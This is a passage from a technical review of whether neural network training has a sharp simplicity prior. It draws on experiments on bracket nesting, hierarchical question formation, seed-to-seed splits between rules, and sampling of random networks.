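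Li and colleagues found a similar attention head in 59 of their 79 question-formation networks. It attended to the main auxiliary and was associated with hierarchical answers, but disabling it changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Is the shorter rule simpler for a Transformer?

Counting is a shorter rule than nesting in ordinary language. It is also shorter in C-RASP, a small programming language that gives a more relevant comparison because it describes computations a Transformer can carry out. C-RASP combines information from different positions only by counting. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), the C-RASP program for nesting has seven lines. Three of them are enough for the counting rule, and they count the opening brackets, count the closing brackets and compare the totals. The other four find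 the violations, count them, check that there are none and combine that result with the comparison of totals.

The extra lines also require more depth. To count violations, the nesting program has to count positions whose status depends on earlier counts, so it has one count inside another. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that programs with counts nested k deep recognise the same sets of strings as Transformers with k layers. The proof applies to Transformers that round most numbers to a fixed precision and have no information about position.

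Such networks cannot check nesting with only one layer. At the end marker, a program with no nested counts can use only the totals. The strings (()) and )(() have the same totals, so the program must give both the same answer, although only (()) is properly nested.

This suggests that the nesting rule may have been unavailable to the one-layer networks, which would explain why none of them came close to it. In that case, 61 of the 66 networks that counted exactly provide no evidence that training prefers the simpler of two available rules. The explanation is not certain, because the networks in the bracket experiment differ from those in the proof. A one-layer network with no information about position couldn't identify the first bracket, yet 18 of the one-layer networks in the experiment based their OOD answers on it.

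Width is a less likely obstacle. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a known method turns a C-RASP program into a Transformer whose width is twice the number of variables plus a constant. The nesting program has seven variables, and Li and colleagues' networks had a width of 64. Changing the number of attention heads per layer had no significant effect on OOD scores.

C-RASP length is only a rough guide to what training will find. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what Transformers find easy with the results of actual training. C-RASP did best, correctly predicting 16 of 19 outcomes on in-distribution tests and 13 of 16 on longer inputs. But it wrongly predicted that small Transformers would fail at a simple lookup task, because it can't describe attention that depends on what a symbol is.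 Hierarchical heads give different positions different weights, so the bracket networks may not check nesting the way the seven-line program does.

Altabaa and colleagues also found that predictions of difficulty were much more reliable than predictions of ease. A theorist can construct weights that solve a task without showing that training will reach them. So even if counting has the shortest program and needs the fewest layers, training may not favour it in a network with more layers than counting needs.

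### Depth, weight decay and architecture

Li and colleagues found that weight decay made different runs more likely to learn the same rule, as a stronger preference for simplicity should. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned to count. Of the 30 trained without it, 18 learned the first-bracket rule and 12 learned to count.

The one-layer result may only reflect what one layer can compute. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks but counting in three-layer ones, and this reversal is harder to explain by what the networks can compute. In a fixed programming language, the length of the shortest program for each rule doesn't depend on the number of layers, so weight decay can't have favoured the rule with lower Kolmogorov complexity at both depths. It may have favoured whichever rule the network could implement with smaller weights, but nobody has measured the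 smallest weights each rule needs at each depth.

The advantage of intermediate depth also appears in grammar tasks. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained ten seeds at each of five depths from two to ten layers. Most seeds at intermediate depths eventually learned the hierarchical rule, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely did. The total size of the weights grew during training at every depth and didn't predict which networks would succeed. The best predictor was how closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree.

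The results also depend on training time. Murty and colleagues found that hierarchical generalisation often improved long after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off, so stopping at that point greatly underestimated it. In the bracket experiment, networks that settled on nesting usually did so long after mastering the training data, whereas counting could appear as they mastered it. Only 53% of the networks settled near either rule before training ended. A defender of a sharp prior can reasonably object that some of the rest had not finished learning, but unfinished learning doesn't explain why other runs settled on different rules.

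In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that depth and seed both affected whether a network learned the full rule on a task with a shortcut. The networks had to judge whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and in one setting the largest number alone gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples. With one layer, at most one run in 30 learned the full rule. With two layers, 16 of 30 runs learned it with one attention head and 23 of 30 with two heads.

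The shortcut fails on a tenth of these data, so the two rules do not fit them equally well. The runs that kept using the shortcut had failed to fit the data, so the split between runs is evidence about training, not about a choice between equally good rules. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs still learned the full rule, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance. A strong penalty on weights can apparently make a network lose a better-fitting rule.

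Architecture can change which rule networks prefer. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the bracket task, and every one scored above 60% OOD, so none learned the rule that only compares counts. An LSTM's ability to count may explain this, even though the same ability seemed to favour the linear rule for questions. If a network already tracks the difference between opening and closing brackets as it reads from left to right, it only has to remember whether that difference ever fell below zero to check nesting. This extra step requires another layer in a Transformer but may be easy for an LSTM. The LSTMs also had about 250,000 weights, compared with at most 153,000 in the Transformers, so size could have contributed.

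Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, measured simplicity relative to each architecture. They trained networks from 100 random seeds on a few ambiguous examples, then revealed further answers that followed one of the candidate rules. A rule's description length was the total prediction error as these answers were revealed, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In one task, the answer in the training examples was both the middle symbol of the string (the hierarchical rule) and the fifth symbol (the linear rule). All 100 convolutional networks, which process short stretches of input at a time, followed the linear rule. Of the Transformers, 69% followed the hierarchical rule exactly and none followed the linear one. The description lengths matched these preferences. Compared with the hierarchical rule, the linear rule's description was 203 nats shorter for the convolutional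 networks and 30 nats longer for the Transformers.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how steep the preference is. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained LSTMs with attention on a single example, in which ten copies of one symbol became 20 copies of another. Of the runs, 40% always added ten, 28% always doubled the number, and 18% always produced 20 symbols. The description lengths were 13.7, 18.2 and 26.4 nats respectively, so more runs learned the shorter rules. But the 4.5-nat gap between adding and doubling implies odds of about 87 to 1 at a = 1, while the actual odds were 1.4 to 1, which gives a ≈ 0.08. With 15 symbols in the example, 83% of runs doubled and 15% added, and the 16-nat gap gives a ≈ 0.11.

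On this measure, LSTMs are biased toward simpler rules, but much too weakly to make nearly all runs agree. The estimate partly depends on how the runs split between rules, because Kharitonov and Chaabouni averaged the description lengths over runs that had already begun to move toward different rules.

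## How training data and model size change the split between rules

Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured only a weak preference for simple rules, so changing the training data should shift how seeds split between rules. Qin and colleagues tested this by training the same 50 seeds on many versions of two grammar tasks. All the runs learned the same rule on some versions, but on others some runs ended at 0%, some at 100%, and many never settled.

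### Centre-embedded sentences

A centre-embedded clause interrupts another clause. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", "who doesn't sing" separates the subject "unicorn" from its verb "does". In a right-branching sentence such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end, so a network can predict "does" from the word just before it. With centre embedding, the network has to retain the subject across a clause that varies in length and may contain a subject of its own. Qin and colleagues argue that a rule based on tree structure handles such sentences more efficiently than one based on word order.

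Only the copying examples can contain centre-embedded sentences, so the group kept the questions fixed and changed what the networks copied. Every network had perfect in-distribution accuracy. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded sentences to copy, but the runs strongly favoured it when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded.

Most of the runs that missed the hierarchical rule didn't learn the linear one either. When the networks had only right-branching sentences to copy, the typical OOD score was about 25%, the same as picking at random from the language's four auxiliaries. Making 1% of the copied sentences (500) centre-embedded was enough to bring the runs to a consistent 0%, the score the linear rule produces. This is hard to reconcile with a sharp prior in favour of "move the first auxiliary". That rule fits the purely right-branching data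 perfectly, so the prior should have produced it there too. The networks seem to have learned something narrower from that data, which didn't determine an answer for an unfamiliar sentence type.

In the second task, tense inflection, the model puts sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. Under the hierarchical rule the verb agrees with the zebra ("smiles"), and under the linear rule it agrees with the nearest noun ("smile"). The main training examples can include centre-embedded sentences if the competing nouns are both singular or both plural. When centre-embedded sentences made up 5% of the examples, most runs scored below chance on right-branching test sentences, so they leaned towards the linear rule. As the share rose to 50%, most runs answered both sentence types correctly. The effect of centre embedding therefore doesn't depend on the copying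 task.

### Runs that never settle

Most of the disagreement between seeds came from mixed data. Qin and colleagues built five training sets with different proportions of the two sentence types and recorded each network's OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps. They measured instability by total variation, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc(t) − Acc(t−1)|

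Acc(t) is the accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. A run that stays at 100% has a total variation of 0, and one that jumps between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a total variation of 60 points.

In all five mixtures, stable runs ended with scores of either 0% or 100%. Runs with intermediate scores were still fluctuating when training stopped, even though the learning rate fell throughout. Balanced mixtures produced more unstable runs than mixtures dominated by one sentence type, where most runs were stable.

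The two peaks are clear only without the unstable runs, as the group acknowledges. Excluding those runs does not guarantee two peaks. A score near 0% or 100% has less room to move, but a network could also remain stable at 50%, and some networks trained on other data did hold steady at intermediate scores.

The swings are also evidence about whether training samples from the posterior. If a run moved freely among the functions that fit the data, it would visit both rules, and the share of time it spent on each would match the share of runs that ended there. Some runs do switch between the rules, but others stay at 0% or 100% on the same data, so at least those aren't moving freely.

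### Few sentence structures or many

The networks with stable intermediate scores were trained on very few kinds of sentence. Qin and colleagues define a data set's diversity as the number of distinct syntax trees in it, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one. They kept 50,000 centre-embedded sentences in the copying set and varied only the number of distinct trees among them.

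| Distinct trees | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | Networks memorise particular structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Scores swing, and seeds disagree |
| 50 or more | Stable | Runs commit to the hierarchical rule |

The group counted a run as committed if its OOD accuracy was above 95% or below 5%. To see what the other stable runs had learned, they compared each test sentence with the training sentences by tree-edit distance, which measures how different two syntax trees are. Networks that had copied only one centre-embedded structure applied the hierarchical rule to that structure and similar ones, but their accuracy fell to about 25% on distant structures. With five structures in the copying set, accuracy no longer depended on distance.

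The same three stages appeared when the data favoured the linear rule. In that experiment, 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, and the group varied the number of trees among the remaining 1%. High diversity led to a stable linear rule. Diversity thus influenced whether a network adopted a general rule, and the balance of sentence types influenced which one.

A simplicity prior explains part of this well. A list of three memorised structures is short and a list of fifty is long, while a general rule stays the same length. Somewhere in between, the list and the rule are equally long, and training runs should split between them.

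### A shallow prior with shifting evidence

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They trained small Transformers on mixtures of tasks. In one setting, each sequence was a series of draws from one of D urns containing different proportions of coloured balls. A network could memorise the D urns or learn a general way to estimate the contents of any urn. The log-odds of memorising over generalising were

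η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training sequences than the other strategy does. The last term is the difference between the two strategies' complexities, each raised to the power β. The group estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. After fitting α, β and γ, they could predict the networks' outputs throughout training almost perfectly, without looking at the weights. Behaviour changed fastest where η crossed zero, as the formula implies.

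The formula describes each network as a weighted blend of the two strategies and gives every seed the same blend, so it produces disagreement between seeds only if η varies by chance from run to run. Small differences in η change the blend a lot when η is near zero and very little when it is far from zero. This matches the pattern in the grammar experiments, where seeds agree on one-sided data and disagree on mixed data.

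The wider the region where seeds disagree, the less steep the prior can be. At a = 1 in the odds formula, a 10/90 split and a 90/10 split are about 6.3 bits apart. If each centre-embedded sentence in the copying set shifted the balance towards the hierarchical rule by a tenth of a bit, 64 sentences, or 0.13% of the 50,000, would move the split from one to the other. Yet in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that seeds split between the two rules when centre-embedded sentences made up 10%, 90% and even 100% of the copying set. If those sentences count as evidence in this way, the learner must discount them heavily. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues includes a discount, because evidence in it grows more slowly than the amount of training.

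The order of learning is harder for this Bayesian account to explain. On the original question data, every run scored 0% OOD at about the time its training loss levelled off, and the hierarchical answers came later. In the urn experiments, models learned the simpler strategy first and sometimes replaced it with a better-fitting one. But in the verb-agreement comparison by Ahuja and colleagues, the hierarchical grammar was the simpler one. If the same holds for questions, the hierarchical rule should have come first. Qin and colleagues similarly object that the Bayesian account explains neither the delay nor the inconsistency between runs.

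### Two rules inside one network

Competition between partly learned rules would also produce agreement on one-sided data and disagreement on mixed data. Ahuja and colleagues found direct signs of this competition in a network partway through training that scored 30% on the OOD questions. They switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. With one selection of heads left on, the network scored 100% on the OOD questions. With another, it scored 0% but still answered every ID question correctly, so the network already contained both rules even though it followed neither consistently.

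The linear subnetwork became detectable after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. Both remained for most of the rest of training. Because the group chose the heads by their performance on a few OOD questions, the search might have assembled a rule that the network wasn't using. This is less likely because the same search failed on untrained networks and found no linear subnetwork after the group added 10,000 examples that contradicted the linear rule. Neither subnetwork turned up in networks with a single head per layer, although these networks generalised about as well as the others.

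Competition between subnetworks explains the swings more naturally than a prior over finished rules does. If two subnetworks both fit the training data, the loss does little to constrain the balance between them, so small updates can shift the model's answers to unfamiliar questions towards either rule. Centre-embedded sentences strengthen one subnetwork, and right-branching sentences strengthen the other. Competition also explains the delay, because the linear subnetwork forms first.

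Rules in one network can also help each other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network that learned to use examples in its prompt (in-context learning) but later lost this ability as a rival strategy took over. The two strategies competed but also cooperated. Changing how the examples in the prompt matched the final query removed the long-run bias towards the rival, and in-context learning, which the network had learned faster, then persisted. The data can therefore determine which strategy persists, even when that strategy's advantage is speed of learning rather than simplicity.

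The two explanations are compatible, since a simplicity prior could explain why one subnetwork is stronger. But they make different predictions about the order of the training sentences. A prior over finished rules predicts the same split whether the centre-embedded sentences come early, late or evenly spread, as long as training runs to completion. If competition has lasting effects, sentences seen early should favour the rule they support. Nobody has yet run that comparison on the grammar tasks with enough seeds to tell which prediction is right.

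### Deeper networks split on grammar

On question formation, the split between rules grew with model size, whereas it should have shrunk if larger networks had a sharper preference for simple rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds per condition for 600,000 steps, twice as long as in the earlier experiments, with centre-embedded sentences making up 90% of the copying set. The three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some ended at 0%.

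The group concludes that three layers are too few to learn either rule fully. If so, the small networks were alike only in not having fully learned either rule. Their shared score of 70% is also weak evidence that they learned the same rule. Two networks that each got an unrelated 70% of the questions right would choose the same auxiliary only 58% of the time, assuming two candidates per question. The six-layer networks each followed a clearer rule, but it was not the same rule in every network.

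Still greater depth is unlikely to restore agreement on the hierarchical rule, since the deepest networks of Murty and colleagues rarely learned it.

Zhao and colleagues found similar changes in arithmetic. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. A cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, and its share of the runs then grew gradually with size. On a counting task, widening the networks first lowered the share of successful runs and later raised it, although the successful runs kept improving with width.

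Seed-to-seed variation complicates claims about what happens at a given model size. A researcher who follows one seed across sizes could plot a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the seed. The same seed also produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different shapes, so reusing it doesn't link the runs across sizes.

### Splits in accuracy and splits in loss

As with the BERT models, accuracy can exaggerate a split. If on every question one network gives the hierarchical auxiliary a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they score 100% and 0%.

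Loss doesn't have this threshold. The loss on a correct answer with probability p is −log p, or 0.67 nats at 51% and 0.71 at 49%, so nearly identical networks have similar losses. Zhao and colleagues plotted this loss for the six-layer grammar networks and still found separate clusters. They confirmed the split with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. The networks in the two clusters therefore give substantially different probabilities, as expected if they follow different rules.

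For addition, averaging the loss over all digits would hide the failures, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong but raises the average only slightly. The group therefore took the highest loss on any symbol in each sequence and averaged that over sequences. This measure also changes continuously with the network's probabilities, and it had two peaks at the same sizes as accuracy.

Loss can't fall below zero, so confident correct answers bunch together at the low end, which can create an extra peak when most runs fail. This is unlikely to explain the six-layer results, because most of those networks succeeded. Plotting the log-odds between the two auxiliaries would remove the remaining doubt.

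### The Qwen models

For larger models, Zhao and colleagues used pretrained Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each of the 80 seeds produced different random weights.

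When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5B models' scores split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. All the 1.5B models scored around 25% or higher. The small models also split in their loss on MMLU (p < 0.001 on the dip test), although the distribution of their overall training loss had a single smooth peak.

The larger model also split, but when the share of MMLU questions was lower. Increasing model size seems to have moved the split to a different mixture rather than eliminated it. The 1.5B models also made five passes through the data, while the 0.5B models made only two, so extra training could account for some of the larger models' consistency.

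The clusters don't correspond to two rules that fit equally well. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model wasn't producing a valid answer letter. Such a model has presumably fitted the multiple-choice part of its training data worse than the others, so its failure is weak evidence about the prior. The grammar split is better evidence because its rules come much closer to fitting equally well.

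Increasing size from three to six layers created a split on questions, while increasing it from 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights removed one on MMLU at a particular mixture. These results don't establish a general tendency for larger models to converge or diverge. A simplicity prior doesn't predict a single direction either, because size can change both which rules a network is able to learn and how strongly it favours the simpler ones. In the urn experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, wider networks had a lower fitted β, so they penalised complexity less and memorised more.

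### Repeating the pretraining for real

Replacing the top of a pretrained model only approximates pretraining it again. All the Qwen runs started with the same lower layers, so the procedure could hide variation that arises by chance while those layers form. It could also create variation, because it removes a working output layer and gives the model limited data to rebuild one.

Smaller models have been retrained from scratch with different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on standard tests was consistent across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. Agreement on individual answers fell from a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 early in training to about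 0.5, which is only moderate (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of the disagreement may come from questions on which the models were close to guessing, so it isn't direct evidence that they learned different rules.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same models to study single skills, including continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned this skill, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The skill appeared abruptly, when attention heads began to attend to the right earlier symbols. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after this change into the model from just before it.

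Here greater consistency comes from faster learning, not from a preference between two fully learned rules. A small model that fails has not yet learned a useful attention pattern, and a larger one usually learns it before training ends. Fehlauer and colleagues found wider convergence in these models, including in tests with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. That convergence could have a similar cause, because models that have learned the same language more completely will agree more often wherever the data determine the answer.

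None of these pretraining experiments used data that supported two rules equally well and then tested which rule the model from each seed had learned. The largest repeated-training experiment that van der Wal and colleagues list produced ten models with the 7-billion-weight design of Llama 2. Those models might have allowed such a test, but their checkpoints were not public when the paper was written.

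## Measuring the prior by sampling random networks

For very small networks, researchers can measure the prior directly by drawing random weights and recording what each untrained network computes. Counting the rules that trained networks follow can't separate the prior from the effects of training.

### Counting what random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the method in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for the output at each combination, completely describes a function. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions.

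1. Draw every weight at random, as at the start of training.
2. Give the network all 128 inputs and write its answers down as a string.
3. Repeat this many times (10^8 for the main plot, 10^10 for the largest sample) and count how often each string appears.
4. Score each string's complexity and plot its frequency against the score.

The score comes from Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and builds a dictionary of its patterns. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary. The group left out functions that appeared only once in 10^8 draws, because their estimated probability would be 10^−8 even if the true value were far lower.

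All the frequent functions had low complexity scores, and probabilities fell roughly exponentially as the score rose. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for a function, gave a similar picture. When the group ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probabilities followed a simple law with no adjustable parameters:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

Here r is a function's rank. An exponential prior with a = 1 takes this form because about 2^K functions are at least as simple as a function of complexity K.

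The law implies that probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude, but even the most frequent function should appear in only about 1.1% of draws, and the top thousand together in about 8%. About one in 4,800 pairs of random networks should compute the same function. The largest sample covers only about eight of the 39 orders, so the rest is extrapolation. This has little effect on the estimated chance of a match, which depends almost entirely on the most frequent functions, and the sample covers those well.

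### Changing the strength of the bias

Training data rule out most of these functions. To test how much the prior matters among those that remain, Mingard and colleagues varied its strength in the 128-input study that produced the nearly flat complexity profile. Their ten-layer network used tanh, a function that squeezes each neuron's output into the range from −1 to 1. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens such a network's bias towards simple functions by making it chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They compared standard deviations from 1 to 8 for the initial weights and used 10^8 random draws to measure the prior.

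They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random initialisations for each target function, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. The function the strongly biased network learned most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas the weakly biased network tended to learn more complex functions. Both did badly on very complex targets. In a related test with 100 training inputs, the two networks' solutions didn't overlap in complexity. In 10,000 samples, the strongly biased network produced no solutions with a complexity score above about 70, and the weakly biased one produced none below it.

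The strength of the bias therefore greatly affected how complex the learned functions were, but even the strongly biased network learned many different functions from different initialisations. Mingard and colleagues call this "not surprising", because 2^64 functions fit the training data.

The flat profile explains the variety better than that number does, because it spreads the probability across all levels of complexity. The number alone isn't enough, since a steep enough prior would give one function nearly all the probability, however many others fitted. A prior can therefore favour simple functions strongly enough for a network to generalise well, but not so strongly that nearly every run learns the same function.

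This is the most direct evidence against a sharp prior, but it shows little about how far the runs diverged. Two functions count as different if they differ on even one of the 64 held-out inputs, so many may have been nearly identical. The group also couldn't make the bias much stronger than in the standard network, so they had no network with *a* well above 1, where the simplest functions would dominate. They expect that too strong a bias would make complex targets hard to learn.

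They could predict the complexity of the learned functions from the prior with this approximation, which averages over training sets of m examples:

P(f | S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S)

ε(f) is the share of all inputs on which f differs from the target. By this formula, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying that chance by the prior gave a good match to the complexities that trained networks reached. If two rules agree on every input that can appear in training, the factor is 1 for both, and the prior alone should determine the split.

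A direct test would choose two rules in advance, train networks only on inputs where the rules agree, and compare how often the trained networks follow each rule with how often random networks do. Sampling is unnecessary for the rules "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit", which agree on 64 of the 128 inputs. An untrained, fully connected network treats all input bits alike, so the two rules have exactly the same prior probability. Networks trained on those 64 inputs should follow each rule equally often, however steep the prior is.

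### Does training sample from this prior?

Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, picks almost evenly from the weight settings that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing trained networks with an estimate of the posterior. In their main experiment, networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The group identified each learned function by its answers on 100 more images, for which about 10^30 different sets of answers were possible.

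The group trained a million networks and drew a million samples from the estimated posterior. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each set, and their probabilities in the two sets usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The group found similar correlations with other training methods and network designs, and on film reviews.

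The match is less remarkable than it seems given 10^30 possible functions. Errors on different images were nearly independent, as in Jordan's experiments, so a function's probability is roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. If each image is about as likely to be misclassified under training as under sampling, most of the 913 functions will also have similar probabilities under both. The average network got fewer than two of the 100 images wrong, so these functions differ mainly in which hard images they miss. The experiment tests how training distributes errors around one good rule, which is an easier case than choosing between two rules that disagree on a whole class of inputs.

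The match doesn't seem to result from stopping the runs as soon as they fitted the data, because it persisted when the group trained networks for another 64 passes. The neural tangent kernel, a model of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps, differed more from SGD. It strongly favoured one function with two errors and missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD results. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the tiny step size is responsible. If so, the variety among ordinary runs comes partly from their step size, not only from the prior over functions.

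### Where training and sampling differ

The estimated posterior came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network exactly only when the network's layers are infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this infinite-width assumption doesn't apply to practical networks. They sampled finite networks directly with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training image correctly.

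With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, networks found by Guess and Check averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, while networks trained with SGD reached 96.3%. Chiang and colleagues had earlier reported similar performance from the two methods. Peleg and Hein traced that result to large initial weights, with which SGD reached only 83.6%. Large weights make the network's answers so confident that once it classifies every training image correctly, the loss is almost zero and learning nearly stops. Making the networks wider improved accuracy with SGD but not with Guess and Check, and adding layers reduced it with both.

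Supporters of the sampling account had asked for this kind of evidence. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the 128-input study, requires evidence that other training methods generalise significantly less well before SGD is credited. But an accuracy of 82.8% from 16 images is also far above the 50% expected from guessing. In this experiment, the prior accounts for most of the improvement over guessing, and gradient descent accounts for the rest.

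The contribution of gradient descent also depends on the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues compared the two approaches on all ten digits, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. To estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that steers away from combinations it has already visited often. Their basic network had the following accuracies.

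| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

As the number of images increases from 30 to 600, the gap narrows in percentage points, but the random networks go from making 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones to 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the ratio falls. So it isn't clear that the two methods would converge with more data. This is hard to check, because a single estimate with 600 images took up to 645 hours.

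Sampling is provably worse than gradient descent in one simplified setting, matrix factorisation, where a model learns a table of numbers as the product of several matrices. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that, for a class of these models, Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well there. Adding layers has the opposite effect to adding width, and with enough layers in a normalised linear model, Guess and Check approaches perfect generalisation. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, also found that depth helped on a toy data set of spirals, where the most common kinds of zero-error network had very high test accuracy.

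Training therefore only approximately samples from the posterior. Two of Peleg and Hein's trained networks must agree on at least 92.6% of the test images on average, since each is wrong on only 3.7%. Two of the sampled networks would agree on about 72% if their errors were unrelated. Gradient descent probably made the runs more alike than sampling would have, so variation that survives training is, if anything, stronger evidence of a shallow prior. This may not hold for grammar tasks, where training could get trapped in basins and preserve differences that would be rare under the posterior.

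Networks can also compute the same function with different weights. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared trained and sampled networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. After both kinds had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, dropped to about 75%. The prior over functions doesn't capture such differences, which appear only after further training.

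### Simplicity depends on the architecture

The prior also depends on how the network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) gave random networks a grid of points and treated their outputs as a greyscale picture. They scored each picture by how much high-frequency detail it contained, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three scores were closely correlated.

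Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. Width made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made every design more likely to compute simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, made functions more complex.

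Transformers combine several of these parts, and transformers with random weights also produced simple sequences. Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias, because one can build them with a bias toward any level of complexity. They constructed a network with no bias toward any frequency. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

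A measured prior is therefore specific to an architecture and initialisation. McCoy and colleagues saw a similar dependence in trained networks, where bounding an LSTM's internal values changed how often it learned the hierarchical rule. A preference for one level of complexity also doesn't single out one function. Nearly all the random ReLU networks had low scores, but there are many different smooth pictures, and a bias towards smoothness doesn't determine which auxiliary should move to the front of a question.

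### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay might create the sharp simplicity prior that random initial weights lack. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* gives some reason to think so, since it relates the smallest weights that can compute a function to the length of the function's shortest program. The proof converts networks into programs and vice versa.

A program can reproduce a looped network with N non-zero weights by listing the position and value of each one. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, and each value takes a fixed number of bits because the network stores weights at fixed precision. The whole description is therefore about N log₂ N bits long. Conversely, the proof encodes a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, which stores information at the same rate. A function of complexity K therefore needs roughly K / log₂ K non-zero weights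 when K is very large.

The approximation is loose at ordinary sizes. For a function of 10,000 bits, K / log₂ K is about 750, while solving N log₂ N = K gives N of about 1,000.

The theorem concerns the best network among looped networks of every size, but ordinary training fixes the size in advance and need not find the best one. The bracket networks of Li and colleagues had one, two or three separate layers and no loop, so the theorem doesn't predict which rule weight decay should have favoured at each depth. Modern training programs also tend to shrink the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the classical interpretation of weight decay as a prior over weights no longer holds.

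### What the measurements leave out

Lempel-Ziv compression is a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but a standard compressor cannot shorten them. The score also depends on how the experimenter orders the inputs. "Copy the first input" gives one block of zeros and one of ones, while "copy the second input" gives four shorter blocks, so the two rules can receive different scores even though their prior probabilities are equal. Such errors matter little across 39 orders of magnitude, but they could hide or reverse a gap of a few bits between two rules.

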